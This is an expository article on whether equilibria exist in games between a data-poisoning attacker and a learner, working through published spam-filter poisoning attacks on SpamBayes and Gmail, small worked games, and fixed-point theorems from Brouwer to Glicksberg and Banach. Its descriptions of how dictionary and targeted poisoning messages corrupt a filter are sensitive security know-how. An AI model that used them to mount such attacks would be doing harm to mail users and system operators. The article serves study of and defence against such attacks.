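# Existence of equilibrium in games between a data attacker and a learner

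## The attacker, the learner and what an equilibrium between them is

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so anyone who can write part of the data has some influence over that behaviour. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds, removes or alters training data to change the model or ranking that an algorithm produces. The people who run the algorithm can respond, for instance by discarding suspicious data, and the attacker can then adapt. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this contest. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Whether a game between an attacker and a learner has an equilibrium depends on factors such as whether the players may randomise and whether small changes in their choices can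 cause sudden jumps in the result.

### A spam filter that spammers help to train

SpamBayes, an open-source email filter, is a convenient example because its arithmetic is simple. It uses messages already labelled spam or legitimate to give each word a raw score between 0 and 1. The score is the fraction of spam messages containing the word, divided by the sum of that fraction and the fraction of legitimate messages containing it. A word found only in spam gets a score of 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail gets 0. The filter combines the scores of a new message's most informative words and classifies the message as legitimate, unsure or spam. Because spam changes over time, an organisation will want to retrain the filter regularly, say every week, on the mail it has received, some of which comes from spammers.

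Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), turned this into an attack. Their attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary English words, in one version a whole dictionary of 98,568 of them. The recipient labels these messages as spam, quite correctly, and the next retraining pushes up the spam score of the words in them. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" occurs in 50 of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. Once 101 dictionary messages have joined the spam pile, the score is about 0.66. (SpamBayes also smooths the raw scores, which changes these figures slightly.)

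Attack messages built from a word list drawn from Usenet discussions caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they made up 1% of the training set. The 1% understates the attacker's effort because the messages are very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. A more selective attacker, such as a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from being seen, needs only the words likely to appear in that one email. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed 30% of the words, this attack changed the classification of 60% of the 20 emails that Nelson and colleagues picked as targets.

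Spammers have tried something similar on Gmail's much larger filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups reporting huge quantities of spam as "not spam", with at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the dictionary attack, which uses correctly labelled emails to get legitimate mail blocked, these attacks corrupt the labels to get spam let through.

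All of these are poisoning attacks, because they change the data that the learner trains on. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and the attacker changes only its input, for example by padding an advertisement with innocent words. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction between attacks at the training stage and attacks at the deployment stage. Older papers often call poisoning attacks causative and evasion attacks exploratory.

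The mathematics of equilibrium is much the same for evasion and poisoning, though, because of adversarial training. In this defence against evasion, the learner produces altered inputs itself, attaches the correct labels and fits the model to them. This turns a problem about finished models into one about training on perturbed data. For example, *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies spammers who rewrite their templates to get past a filter. The learner fits its model to a perturbed copy of the training sample, which stands in for the mail that will arrive later. As in poisoning, one player picks a data set, the other picks a model, and the result for each depends on both choices. The learner's aim still differs, because against evasion the model should do well on the perturbed data, while under poisoning it should do well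 on clean data, and the learner cannot tell which of its data are clean.

### Turning the attack into a game

The game has two players, a learner and an attacker. The learner is the algorithm together with whoever runs it. The attacker may represent many people. For example, Brückner and colleagues treat all senders of email, honest and abusive, as a single opponent.

A player's strategy set is everything that player is allowed to choose. The attacker is usually limited to a certain number of altered points. For example, the attacker may choose any data set that differs from a clean training set by at most 101 added messages. Nelson and colleagues narrow the set further by letting the attacker write any message body but not the headers, and by assuming that every attack message enters the training set with the label "spam". The learner's strategy set is a range of model parameters. For SpamBayes,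 the learner would choose a score between 0 and 1 for every word.

That choice for the learner is usual in the mathematics, but it fits poisoning a little awkwardly, because a learner who fits the model to whatever data arrive does nothing to resist the attack. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) therefore lets the defender choose a whole training procedure. The attacker chooses how to generate the training data and the later test data, the procedure trains a classifier on the training data, and both players gain or lose according to the classifier's errors. One such procedure filters out suspicious points before training, and a learner who has that option is also a defender.

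The third ingredient is a payoff for each player, a number that the player tries to make large. When the learner chooses parameters w and the attacker chooses data D, the learner's payoff is L(w, D) and the attacker's is A(w, D). The game is zero-sum if the two payoffs always add up to zero, so that any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

Whether an attack on a filter is zero-sum depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an attack makes the filter lose 100 legitimate emails, one of which is a rival's bid. For a saboteur who wants the filter to be useless, all 100 of the recipient's losses are gains, so the game is zero-sum. A contractor who only wants to block the rival's bid gains from one lost email. The other 99 hurt the recipient but bring the contractor nothing, or even do the contractor harm by alerting the recipient, so the game is not zero-sum even though the messages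 and the filter are the same. Barreno and colleagues assume opposed interests to simplify the exposition and say that their arguments carry over to other cost functions. Brückner and colleagues argue that a learner who prepares for an attacker bent on maximum damage, when the attacker only wants profit, will often be too pessimistic and may end up with a worse filter.

The game can also fail to be zero-sum because the two players' payoffs are computed on different data. If the learner's payoff measures how well the model fits the poisoned training set, while the attacker's measures errors on clean mail, the payoffs will not cancel, however hostile the attacker is.

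Last, the game has to specify what each player knows. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the training data, the type of model and its settings, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about the system, with grey-box attackers in between. The standard game-theoretic assumption is different. In Brückner and colleagues' game, both players know both payoff functions and both strategy sets, but each moves without seeing the other's move. This is a demanding assumption about a spammer and a mail provider, and much of the practical meaning of an equilibrium depends on it. When one player commits first and the other can see that move, a different notion, the Stackelberg equilibrium, applies.

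### Best responses, and a game without a settled outcome

A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff against fixed choices by everyone else. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. For the learner and the attacker, a pair (w\*, D\*) is an equilibrium when

- L(w\*, D\*) ≥ L(w, D\*) for every w that the learner could choose, and
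- A(w\*, D\*) ≥ A(w\*, D) for every D that the attacker could choose.

In each line, one player's choice varies while the other's stays fixed. The definition does not cover both players changing their choices at the same time, and it does not require the outcome to be good for anyone.

A small game shows how an equilibrium can fail to exist. The attacker has two options: crude points, which do a lot of damage but are easy to spot, and discreet points, which do less damage but look genuine. The defender can filter the training data or leave them alone. The numbers are invented and give the defender's loss of accuracy in percentage points. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker wants this loss to be high.

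| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Crude points** | 12 | 2 |
| **Discreet points** | 4 | 6 |

The filter stops all crude points but no discreet ones, and it always lowers accuracy by 2 points because it throws away some genuine data. The entries in the right-hand column are therefore 0 + 2 = 2 for crude points and 4 + 2 = 6 for discreet points.

This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, that is, in single definite choices, because in each of the four cells one player would do better by switching. If the attacker sends crude points and there is no filter, the defender would switch the filter on and lose 2 instead of 12. With the filter on, the attacker would switch to discreet points and gain 6 instead of 2. Against discreet points, the defender would switch the filter off and lose 4 instead of 6. With the filter off, the attacker would switch back to crude points and gain 12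 instead of 4.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Suppose the defender filters with probability q. The defender's average loss is then 12(1 − q) + 2q = 12 − 10q against crude points and 4(1 − q) + 6q = 4 + 2q against discreet points. If one loss is larger, the attacker will use only that option. The defender does best by making the two losses equal, which gives q = 2/3. Now suppose the attacker sends crude points with probability p. The defender's average loss is 4 + 8p without the filter and 6 − 4p with it, and these are equal at p = 1/6. With these probabilities, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the pair is an equilibrium, and the defender's average loss is 5⅓ points.

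That number is the value of the game. Without randomising, the defender would do best to filter always, and could lose 6 against an attacker who knew this. An attacker who did not randomise could be sure of inflicting a loss of only 4. By randomising, the defender can hold the expected loss to 5⅓, and the attacker can guarantee that it is at least 5⅓. The value is an average, and in one round out of eighteen (1/6 × 1/3) the attacker uses crude points when the defender is not filtering, and the defender loses the full 12.

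If the filter lowers accuracy by 3 points instead of 2, the defender still filters two thirds of the time, but the attacker sends crude points a quarter of the time instead of a sixth. Each player's mixture has to keep the other player indifferent, so the other player's payoffs determine it.

### An equilibrium is a fixed point

Replacing each player's choice with the best response to the other's choice defines a map from pairs of choices to pairs of choices. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, meaning a pair that the map sends to itself. The map for the game in the table has no fixed point. It sends (crude, no filter) to (crude, filter), then to (discreet, filter), then to (discreet, no filter), and then back to (crude, no filter).

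If the players can randomise, the four cells become the corners of a square, in which each point (p, q) is a pair of mixtures. The attacker's best response is p = 1 when q is below 2/3 and p = 0 when q is above it. At exactly 2/3, every p is equally good. The defender's best response switches from q = 0 to q = 1 as p rises past 1/6, and at exactly 1/6 every q is equally good. Because of these ties, the best-response map sends each point to a set of points, and a fixed point is one that belongs to the set it is sent to. The only fixed point is (1/6, 2/3).

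Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, used a fixed-point theorem on this kind of map to prove that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. A learner who chooses real-valued parameters has infinitely many pure strategies, and so does an attacker who can shift data points by any small amount. Proving that an equilibrium exists in such games requires further conditions on the strategy sets and payoffs.

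The learner can still lose accuracy at an equilibrium. In the table, the defender plays perfectly and loses 5⅓ points. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) computes an approximate equilibrium strategy for a filter on a collection of 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controls a fifth of the training data. Under the best attack considered, accuracy was 85.6% when the defender mixed two filter strengths and 86.1% with three. About one email in seven was therefore misclassified, though some of those errors would presumably occur without an attacker.

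The existence of an equilibrium doesn't mean that the players will reach it. If they start in any cell of the table and in every round play the best response to the other's last move, they cycle through the four cells forever and never settle on (1/6, 2/3). Even players who started at (1/6, 2/3) would have no positive reason to stay, because each player's options are all equally good there. Games that are not zero-sum can also have several equilibria. Brückner and colleagues point out that if the learner prepares for one and the attacker for another, the resulting pair of choices need not be an equilibrium, and its cost to either player can be arbitrarily high. They consider it rational to expect equilibrium play only when both players move simultaneously, know each other's costs and options, and try to minimize their own cost, and the game has only one equilibrium.

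## How fixed-point theorems prove that an equilibrium exists

Each player in the filter game has only two options, so the equilibrium can be found by drawing the two best-response curves and seeing where they cross. This is impossible with thousands of model parameters or data points, so a proof has to use general properties of the best-response map. A fixed-point theorem gives a short set of properties that guarantee a map has a fixed point.

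### Brouwer's theorem

Suppose a website publishes a score w between 0 and 1 for a product. The genuine ratings average 0.2, and an attacker controls a tenth of all ratings and gives each of them the same value d. The learner minimizes squared error over all the ratings, so its best response is their mean, w = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1d = 0.18 + 0.1d. The attacker wants d to be high, but ratings far from the published score look suspicious, so let the attacker's payoff be d − (d − w)². The attacker's best response is then d = w + 0.5, capped at 1.

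Substituting the attacker's response into the learner's gives a function f that maps each score w to another score. For w up to 0.5, f(w) = 0.23 + 0.1w, and above that, f(w) = 0.28. An equilibrium is a score with f(w) = w, which here is 0.23/0.9, or about 0.256. The attacker's ratings are then about 0.756.

We can prove that such a score exists without solving for it, using only the fact that f is continuous and maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself. Let g(x) = f(x) − x. Then g(0) = f(0) is at least 0, and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(x) = 0 for some x in the interval. At that x, f(x) = x, so x is a fixed point of f.

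Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of dimensions: every continuous map from a non-empty, compact, convex set in n-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. In finite dimensions, a compact set is one that is closed (it contains its boundary) and bounded. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The proof is harder in higher dimensions, but simple examples show why the theorem needs each condition:

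- Adding 1 to every real number is a continuous map without a fixed point. The real line is not bounded.
- The map (x + 1)/2 sends the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1 to themselves. Its only candidate for a fixed point is 1, the missing endpoint.
- A quarter-turn of a circle moves every point. A circle without its interior is not convex.
- The map that sends x to 1 when x ≤ 1/2 and to 0 otherwise jumps over its would-be fixed point.

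### Ties, and Kakutani's theorem

Brouwer's theorem applies to the rating game because each player always has exactly one best response. In the filter game, best responses can tie, so the best-response map F is set-valued, and a fixed point is an x in F(x).

Kakutani proved a fixed-point theorem for set-valued functions in 1941. Let S be a non-empty, compact, convex set in n-dimensional space, and let F assign to each x in S a non-empty, closed, convex subset of S. Suppose also that F has a closed graph, meaning that if points x₁, x₂, … converge to x, and points y₁, y₂, … with each yₖ in F(xₖ) converge to y, then y belongs to F(x). Then F has a fixed point, which is a point x that belongs to F(x). The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry "Kakutani theorem" does not list the convexity of S as a condition, but the theorem is false without it, because a quarter-turn of a circle moves every point.

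The jumping map above shows why F needs a closed graph and convex values. Let F(x) be {1} to the left of 1/2 and {0} to the right. If F(1/2) = {1}, there is no fixed point, and the graph is not closed because F(x) = {0} at every point just to the right of 1/2 but F(1/2) does not contain 0. Setting F(1/2) = {0, 1} closes the graph, but {0, 1} is not convex and there is still no fixed point. If F(1/2) is the whole interval from 0 to 1, all the conditions hold, and 1/2 is a fixed point. Ties fill the gap in the filter game in the same way.

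Kakutani's theorem follows from Brouwer's. Suppose S is a polygon, and divide it into small triangles. At each corner v of a triangle, pick one point of F(v), and interpolate linearly between the corners. This gives a continuous map from S to itself, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The fixed point is a weighted average of the values picked at three nearby corners. Let the triangles shrink. By compactness, the fixed points, the weights and the picked values all converge along some subsequence. Let x\* be the limit of the fixed points. The limits of the picked values belong to F(x\*) because the graph is closed, and their weighted average, which is x\*, belongs to F(x\*) because that set is convex. The same argument works in higher dimensions, with a small extra step if S has curved sides.

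To apply the theorem to a game, we need best responses to have a closed graph, which follows from Berge's maximum theorem. If a payoff u(x, y) is jointly continuous, meaning that it changes little when both choices change a little, and the player chooses x from a compact set, then the highest achievable payoff is continuous in y and the set of best responses has a closed graph. To see why the graph is closed, suppose xₖ is a best response to yₖ for every k, with xₖ converging to x and yₖ to y. Then u(xₖ, yₖ) ≥ u(x′, yₖ) for any alternative x′. In the limit, u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y), so x is a best response to y. Berge's full theorem also allows the set of available choices to vary continuously with y, as it might for an attacker whose budget depends on what the learner does.

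### Equilibria without randomising

Together, these results show that a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies if it meets two conditions. First, every player's strategy set is a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space. Second, every player's payoff is jointly continuous in all players' choices and quasi-concave in the player's own choice. Quasi-concave means that, for any number c, the choices that yield at least c form a convex set. If the choice is a single real number, this means the payoff has no dip between two higher points.

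The proof checks the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for the map that sends each combination of choices to the players' best responses. A continuous payoff has a maximum on a compact set, so a best response always exists. Quasi-concavity means that the set of choices with at least a given payoff is convex, so the set of best responses, which yield at least the maximum, is convex. By Berge's theorem the map's graph is closed, so each set of best responses is closed too. By Kakutani's theorem, some combination of choices belongs to its own set of best responses, so it is an equilibrium. In slides for an MIT course on networks, Sadler attributes the existence theorem to Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan, and states it for concave payoffs, a narrower class than quasi-concave ones.

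The filter game does not meet the conditions, since two separate options, such as filtering and not filtering, do not form a convex set. Convex strategy sets alone do not guarantee a pure equilibrium. Suppose the attacker picks a value x between 0 and 1 for the poisoned points, the defender picks a value y in the same range at which to look for them, and the damage is the distance |x − y|. This zero-sum game has compact, convex strategy sets and continuous payoffs, but no pure equilibrium. If x and y differ, the defender would move to x, and if they are equal, the attacker would move away.

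Quasi-concavity is the condition that fails. Against y = 1/2, the attacker does at least 0.4 of damage when x is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, but less for any x in between. This pattern is quite plausible in practice. For example, very crude and very discreet attacks may both work better than a compromise.

The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which the attacker picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and the defender always picks 1/2. The average damage is (y + 1 − y)/2 = 1/2 whatever y the defender picks, and the attacker can't do more than 1/2 damage against y = 1/2.

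### Glicksberg's theorem

This is a special case of a theorem that Glicksberg (1952) proved in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*. A game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if every strategy set is non-empty and compact and every payoff is jointly continuous. The theorem requires no convexity condition on the strategy sets or the payoffs.

Randomising provides the convexity that the fixed-point theorems need. A player's mixed strategies form a convex set, because choosing at random between two mixed strategies is itself a mixed strategy. The player's expected payoff is linear in their own mixed strategy, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response.

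Kakutani's original theorem does not apply to probability distributions over infinitely many choices, because they form an infinite-dimensional set. Glicksberg extended the theorem to a large class of infinite-dimensional spaces. He approximated the set by the convex hull of finitely many of its points, applied Kakutani's theorem there, and refined the approximation. He then applied the extended theorem to the best-response map on mixed strategies.

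The set of mixtures also has to be compact, and whether it is depends on how convergence is defined. Under weak convergence, a sequence of distributions converges if the average of every continuous function converges. For example, the strategy of always picking 1/k converges, as k grows, to the strategy of always picking 0, because h(1/k) approaches h(0) for every continuous function h. With this definition, the distributions on a compact set form a compact set, and the average of a continuous payoff changes continuously with the mixtures.

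Glicksberg noted that the theorem implies that a zero-sum game has a value. He also noted that the theorem still holds if players may use only some mixtures, as long as the permitted ones form a closed convex set. It would therefore cover an attacker who can add at most 1,000 points in any one attack and at most 100 on average.

### The proof by finite grids

Another proof of Glicksberg's theorem doesn't need an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. It approximates the game by finite games, which have mixed equilibria by Nash's theorem. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this proof in four steps for strategy sets that are compact metric spaces, meaning compact sets with a notion of distance.

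1. **Make a grid.** Choose a small number φ. A continuous function on a compact metric space is uniformly continuous, so there is a distance ε such that moving every player's choice by less than ε changes no payoff by more than φ. Divide each strategy set into finitely many cells, small enough that any two points of a cell are less than ε apart, and pick one representative in each. Now change the payoffs so that every choice counts as the representative of its cell. No payoff changes by more than φ, and the new game is in effect finite.

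2. **Apply Nash's theorem.** The finite game has a mixed equilibrium, g, where the gain from deviating is at most 0.

3. **Return to the original payoffs.** Suppose a player deviates from g in the original game. The payoff from deviating may be up to φ higher than in the finite game, and the payoff from staying may be up to φ lower. The gain from deviating is therefore at most φ + 0 + φ = 2φ. This makes g an approximate equilibrium of the original game, or more precisely a 2φ-equilibrium.

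4. **Refine the grid.** Repeat this with a sequence of values of φ that goes to zero. Since the set of mixed strategies is compact, some subsequence of the approximate equilibria converges. For each of them, and for every possible deviation, the payoff from deviating is at most the payoff from staying plus 2φ. Both payoffs are continuous, so the inequality survives in the limit, where φ is zero. The limit is an exact equilibrium.

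Ma and colleagues justify the last step on the grounds that the set of pure strategies is compact. The step requires the set of mixed strategies to be compact, but this follows from the compactness of the first set, so the argument is easy to repair.

The game with damage |x − y| shows how the proof works. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal cells with midpoints 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. Replacing x and y by the midpoints of their cells moves each by at most 0.05, so the damage changes by at most φ = 0.1. In one equilibrium of the resulting finite game, the attacker chooses 0.05 or 0.95 with equal probability, the defender chooses 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability, and the average damage is 0.45. In the original game, the defender still cannot gain by deviating, but the attacker could raise the average damage to 0.5 by switching to 0, a gain of 0.05. The proof guarantees only that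 the gain is at most 0.2.

With a hundred cells, the attacker uses 0.005 and 0.995, the defender uses 0.495 and 0.505, and the possible gain falls to 0.005. As the number of cells grows, these strategies approach the exact equilibrium, in which the attacker uses only 0 and 1 and the defender always chooses 1/2.

In this example, we can see what the strategies converge to. In general, the proof shows only that some subsequence converges, and gives no way to find it. A fine grid gives an approximate equilibrium, but that may be far from any exact one. Ma and colleagues point out that two games with almost the same payoffs can have very different equilibria.

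### Banach's theorem gives more, under a stronger condition

None of the theorems so far implies that there is only one equilibrium. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give an example in which two people each either insist on their favourite evening out or accept the other's. If exactly one of them insists, that person gets 5 and the other gets 1. Otherwise both get nothing. The game has two pure equilibria, in which one person insists and the other accepts, and a mixed one in which each accepts with probability 1/6.

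Banach's theorem gives conditions under which a map f from a set to itself has exactly one fixed point, and applying f repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. The theorem requires f to be a contraction, meaning that there is a number L below 1 such that the distance between f(x) and f(y) is never more than L times the distance between x and y. It also requires the set to be complete, meaning that every sequence whose points get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the set. There can't be two fixed points, because f would have to bring them closer together and also leave both where they are.

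The map in the rating game is a contraction with L = 0.1, the attacker's share of the ratings. If the learner starts with a score of 0 and the two players take turns responding, the score moves to 0.23, then 0.253, then 0.2553, and each round removes nine tenths of the remaining error. Banach's theorem doesn't require convexity or compactness, and it also holds in infinite dimensions.

The factor L has to be strictly below 1. The map 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1 leaves distances unchanged, so L is 1. It has a fixed point at 1/2, but applying it repeatedly from 0 alternates between 1 and 0. A map that shrinks every distance can still have no fixed point if the shrinking factor gets arbitrarily close to 1. For example, the map x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards brings any two points closer together, but it has no fixed point because 1/x is always positive.

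In games, a contraction means that the players' combined reactions to each other are moderate. Best responses that jump, as in the filter game, cannot satisfy this condition. Rosen gave a weaker condition that still guarantees a unique equilibrium in games with concave payoffs.

### When even randomising does not help

Games that fail only the convexity conditions still have mixed equilibria by Glicksberg's theorem. If the strategy sets are not compact or the payoffs are not continuous, a game may have no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

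Suppose an attacker can add any number m of points to a training set of 100 genuine ones, and the attacker's payoff is the poisoned share of the data, m/(m + 100). Whatever the learner does, the attacker gains by adding one more point. Randomising does not help, because the attacker could improve any mixture by adding one point to every outcome, so no equilibrium exists. The attacker's strategy set is not compact because it has no upper limit. A learner who can choose any real number as a parameter has the same problem in principle, and modellers often bound the parameters for this reason.

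A limit must also include its endpoint. Suppose the attacker may control any share of the data strictly below 20%, and the payoff is that share. Then 19.9% is better than 19%, and 19.99% is better still. Any mixture of shares has an average below 20%, and a single share between that average and 20% does better, so again there is no best response.

A jump in the payoff can also leave the attacker without a best response, even when the strategy set is compact. Suppose a filter removes every point at a distance of 1 or more from the centre of the data, and the damage from any other point equals its distance. The attacker can choose any distance from 0 to 2. From any distance below 1, the attacker can do more damage by moving closer to 1, but a point at 1 is removed. Error counts also jump, because a tiny change in a model can move an email across the decision boundary.

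Some of these failures have little practical meaning. If the rule said "at most 20%" or the filter removed only points beyond a distance of 1, the attacker would have a best response. Even under the original rule, an attacker who stops at 19.9% loses almost nothing. Leaving the attacker without a limit is a more serious flaw in the model, because only unrealistically large choices come close to the best possible payoff. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary, and some games against data filters have mixed equilibria even though their payoffs are discontinuous.

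### A hypothesis-testing game

Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, analyse a game to which Glicksberg's theorem applies directly. A defender receives n observations and decides whether they come from a normal user or an attacker. One possible application is detecting image tampering. The game is closer to evasion than to poisoning because the defender does not train a model on the data, but the attacker still chooses where the data come from and the defender chooses how to process them.

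Each observation is one of finitely many symbols. A normal user draws n symbols independently from a known distribution p. An attacker picks another distribution q from a set Q, at a cost c(q), and draws the n symbols from q. The defender picks a test, which gives every possible sequence of n symbols a probability of raising the alarm.

The attacker's payoff is the probability of escaping detection minus the attacker's cost, c(q). The defender wants to minimise the probability of missing an attacker plus γ times the probability of a false alarm, where γ > 0 depends on how common attacks are and how harmful each type of error is. The game is not zero-sum, because false alarms do not affect the attacker and the attacker's cost does not affect the defender.

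The conditions of Glicksberg's theorem are easy to check. A test is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each possible sequence, so the set of tests is a finite-dimensional cube, which is compact. Yasodharan and Loiseau assume that Q is closed, and it is bounded because it consists of probability distributions over finitely many symbols, so it is compact too. The error probabilities are finite sums of products of continuous functions, and they assume that the cost is continuous, so both payoffs are jointly continuous. The game therefore has a mixed equilibrium. Yasodharan and Loiseau also assume that every symbol has a positive probability and that a unique attack, q\*, minimizes the cost, but the existence proof needs neither assumption.

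Glicksberg's theorem does not describe the equilibrium, but the form of the defender's strategy is easy to work out in this game. Let q̄(x) be the probability that an attacker produces the sequence x, averaged over the attacker's equilibrium mixture. The defender's payoff against this mixture is −1 + Σₓ a(x)(q̄(x) − γp(x)), where a(x) is the probability that the defender raises the alarm on x. The defender can maximise each term separately, so the best test raises the alarm if q̄(x) is greater than γp(x) and stays silent if it is smaller. This is a likelihood ratio test, the standard test in classical statistics for deciding between two distributions.

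If the two sides are equal, the defender is indifferent between raising the alarm and staying silent, but the alarm probability still affects the attacker's incentives. Yasodharan and Loiseau set this probability to its average over the defender's original equilibrium mixture. This leaves the attacker's payoffs unchanged, so the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. The defender therefore never needs to randomise between tests, although the chosen test's decision may be random for some sequences.

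As an example with invented numbers, let the symbols be 0 and 1, let a normal user produce each with probability 1/2, and set n = 2 and γ = 1. Suppose the attacker produces a 1 with probability 0.7 or 0.9, choosing between these at random with equal probability. The sequence 11 then has an average probability of (0.49 + 0.81)/2 = 0.65 under an attack and 0.25 otherwise, so the test raises the alarm. The test does not raise the alarm for 10, 01 or 00, because their probabilities under an attack are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05, all below 0.25. Under an attack, the two symbols are not independent, because both depend on which distribution the attacker picked. Each is a 1 with an average probability of 0.8, so if they were independent, 11 would have probability 0.8² = 0.64 instead of 0.65. This differs slightly from the usual test, in which the samples are independent under both hypotheses.

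The attacker may have to randomise, because the probability of escaping detection is not quasi-concave in q. Yasodharan and Loiseau computed best responses for two symbols, with a normal user producing 1s half the time and an attacker producing them between 70% and 90% of the time. The lowest-cost attack was 80%, and the cost of any other was its distance from 80%. With 200 observations, the defender's best response to the 80% attack was a threshold of 133 ones. The attacker's best response to that threshold was to switch to 70%, at an extra cost of 0.1, because by a normal approximation this raises the chance of escaping from almost zero to more than a tenth.

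With 200 observations, the two best-response curves did not meet, which suggests that no pure equilibrium exists. With 250 observations, they met at an attack of 80% and a threshold of 166. Neither result is a proof, because the calculation covered only 100 possible attacks and only tests with a fixed threshold.

Although the game is not zero-sum, it has the same best responses as a zero-sum game, as Yasodharan and Loiseau show in an appendix. In that zero-sum game, the attacker's payoff is the probability of a miss plus γ times the probability of a false alarm, minus the cost c(q). The attacker's choice does not affect the false-alarm term, and the defender's choice does not affect the cost, so adding the first to the attacker's payoff and the second to the defender's leaves their best responses unchanged. The two games therefore have the same equilibria. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium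 strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. So the mismatch that Brückner and colleagues warn about does not arise here, even if the defender and the attacker prepare for different equilibria.

If the defender instead has to keep the probability of a false alarm below a fixed limit and minimises only the probability of a miss, the set of permitted tests is still compact, and the same proof gives a mixed equilibrium. If there are only two symbols and every possible attack produces more 1s than a normal user does, no fixed-point theorem is needed, because a single threshold test is best for the defender against every attack. The attacker then only has to maximise a continuous payoff against that test, which gives an equilibrium in which neither player randomises over strategies.

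## Continuous operator games and their existence theorem

Ma and colleagues give their grid proof of Glicksberg's theorem in order to apply the theorem to attacks on rankings. Their learner receives pairwise comparisons, each recording that someone preferred one candidate to another, and combines them into a ranking of all the candidates. The attacker can add, delete or reverse comparisons, and wants a particular candidate to come first.

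The running example, which is invented, has two candidates, Ann and Bob. The learner's score for Ann is the share of comparisons she wins. She wins 40 of 100 genuine comparisons, so her score is 0.4 and Bob comes first. An attacker who can reverse up to 30 comparisons can move her score anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. Ann comes first or ties if her score is at least 0.5.

### The attack as a composition of two maps

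Ma and colleagues describe each player by an operator, or map. The attacker's operator, T_A, takes the attacker's desired result and returns data meant to produce it. The learner's operator, T_R, takes data and returns a result. Applying T_A and then T_R therefore turns the desired result into the actual one. If the two are the same, the attack has succeeded, and the desired result is a fixed point of the composition.

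In the example, the fixed points are exactly the feasible targets. T_A turns a target of 0.6 into data in which Ann wins 60 comparisons, and T_R turns these data into a score of 0.6. The same holds for 0.5 or 0.7, but not for 0.8, because no permitted change to the data produces that score.

Many data sets can produce the same score, since the attacker can choose which 20 comparisons to reverse. Ma and colleagues at first let T_A return all the suitable data sets, but they define fixed points only for operators that return a single result. The attacker must therefore pick one data set for each target. In their attack on HodgeRank, a least-squares ranking method, the attacker picks the one closest to the original data.

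They also use the term more loosely, calling every ranking with the desired winner a fixed point "to some degree", because the winner stays first under the composition. This is a weaker property. With a third candidate, Cem, a map could swap the rankings Ann–Bob–Cem and Ann–Cem–Bob. Ann would stay first, but neither ranking would be a fixed point. The weaker property would be enough for an attacker who only cares about the winner.

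In the game with product ratings, the attacker's map took the published score and returned the most profitable ratings against it, so a fixed point was an equilibrium. The composition here is not a best-response map, because T_A starts from a desired score and works backwards to the data. A fixed point shows that the attacker has inverted the learner's algorithm correctly, but the attacker might still have done better with other data.

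### From rankings to scores

Ma and colleagues give two reasons why they can't apply Kakutani's theorem to the game as it stands. One is that the game is not zero-sum, but the theorem doesn't require a zero-sum game, because it only concerns the best-response map. Glicksberg gives the two players in his proof separate payoff functions.

Their other reason is that the rankings with the desired winner do not form a convex set. This is correct, since the average of the rankings (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), written as lists of positions, is (1, 2.5, 2.5), which is not a ranking. But it only rules out applying the theorem to the rankings themselves. In one election that they study, which has 14 candidates, 13! or about 6.2 billion rankings put a given candidate first. This set of rankings is finite, and the probability distributions over it do form a convex set.

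They solve this by replacing rankings with real-valued scores. If θᵢ is the score of candidate i and the attacker wants candidate 1 to win, the target set consists of all lists of scores with θᵢ ≤ θ₁ for every other i. Any weighted average of two such lists also satisfies these inequalities, so the set is convex. Scores also let the attacker avoid a computationally difficult optimisation over whole rankings.

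Kakutani's theorem requires compactness as well as convexity. The target set is not compact because it is unbounded, since doubling all the scores in a list leaves the winner first. The inequalities also allow ties, so a list in which all scores are equal belongs to the target set of every candidate. An attacker who wants a clear win could require a fixed lead, θ₁ ≥ θᵢ + δ with δ > 0, which keeps the set closed and convex.

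### Why the composition is not a contraction

After setting up the convex target set, Ma and colleagues state a proposition meant to show that continuous operators have fixed points. It is a version of Banach's theorem, so it requires the operator to be a contraction, with a factor L below 1, which is a much stronger condition than continuity.

This does not fit the attack. If the composition returns every feasible target unchanged, it is the identity map on those targets and does not shrink the distances between them. In the example, 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.1 apart both before and after the attack is computed. L must therefore be at least 1 whenever there are at least two feasible targets.

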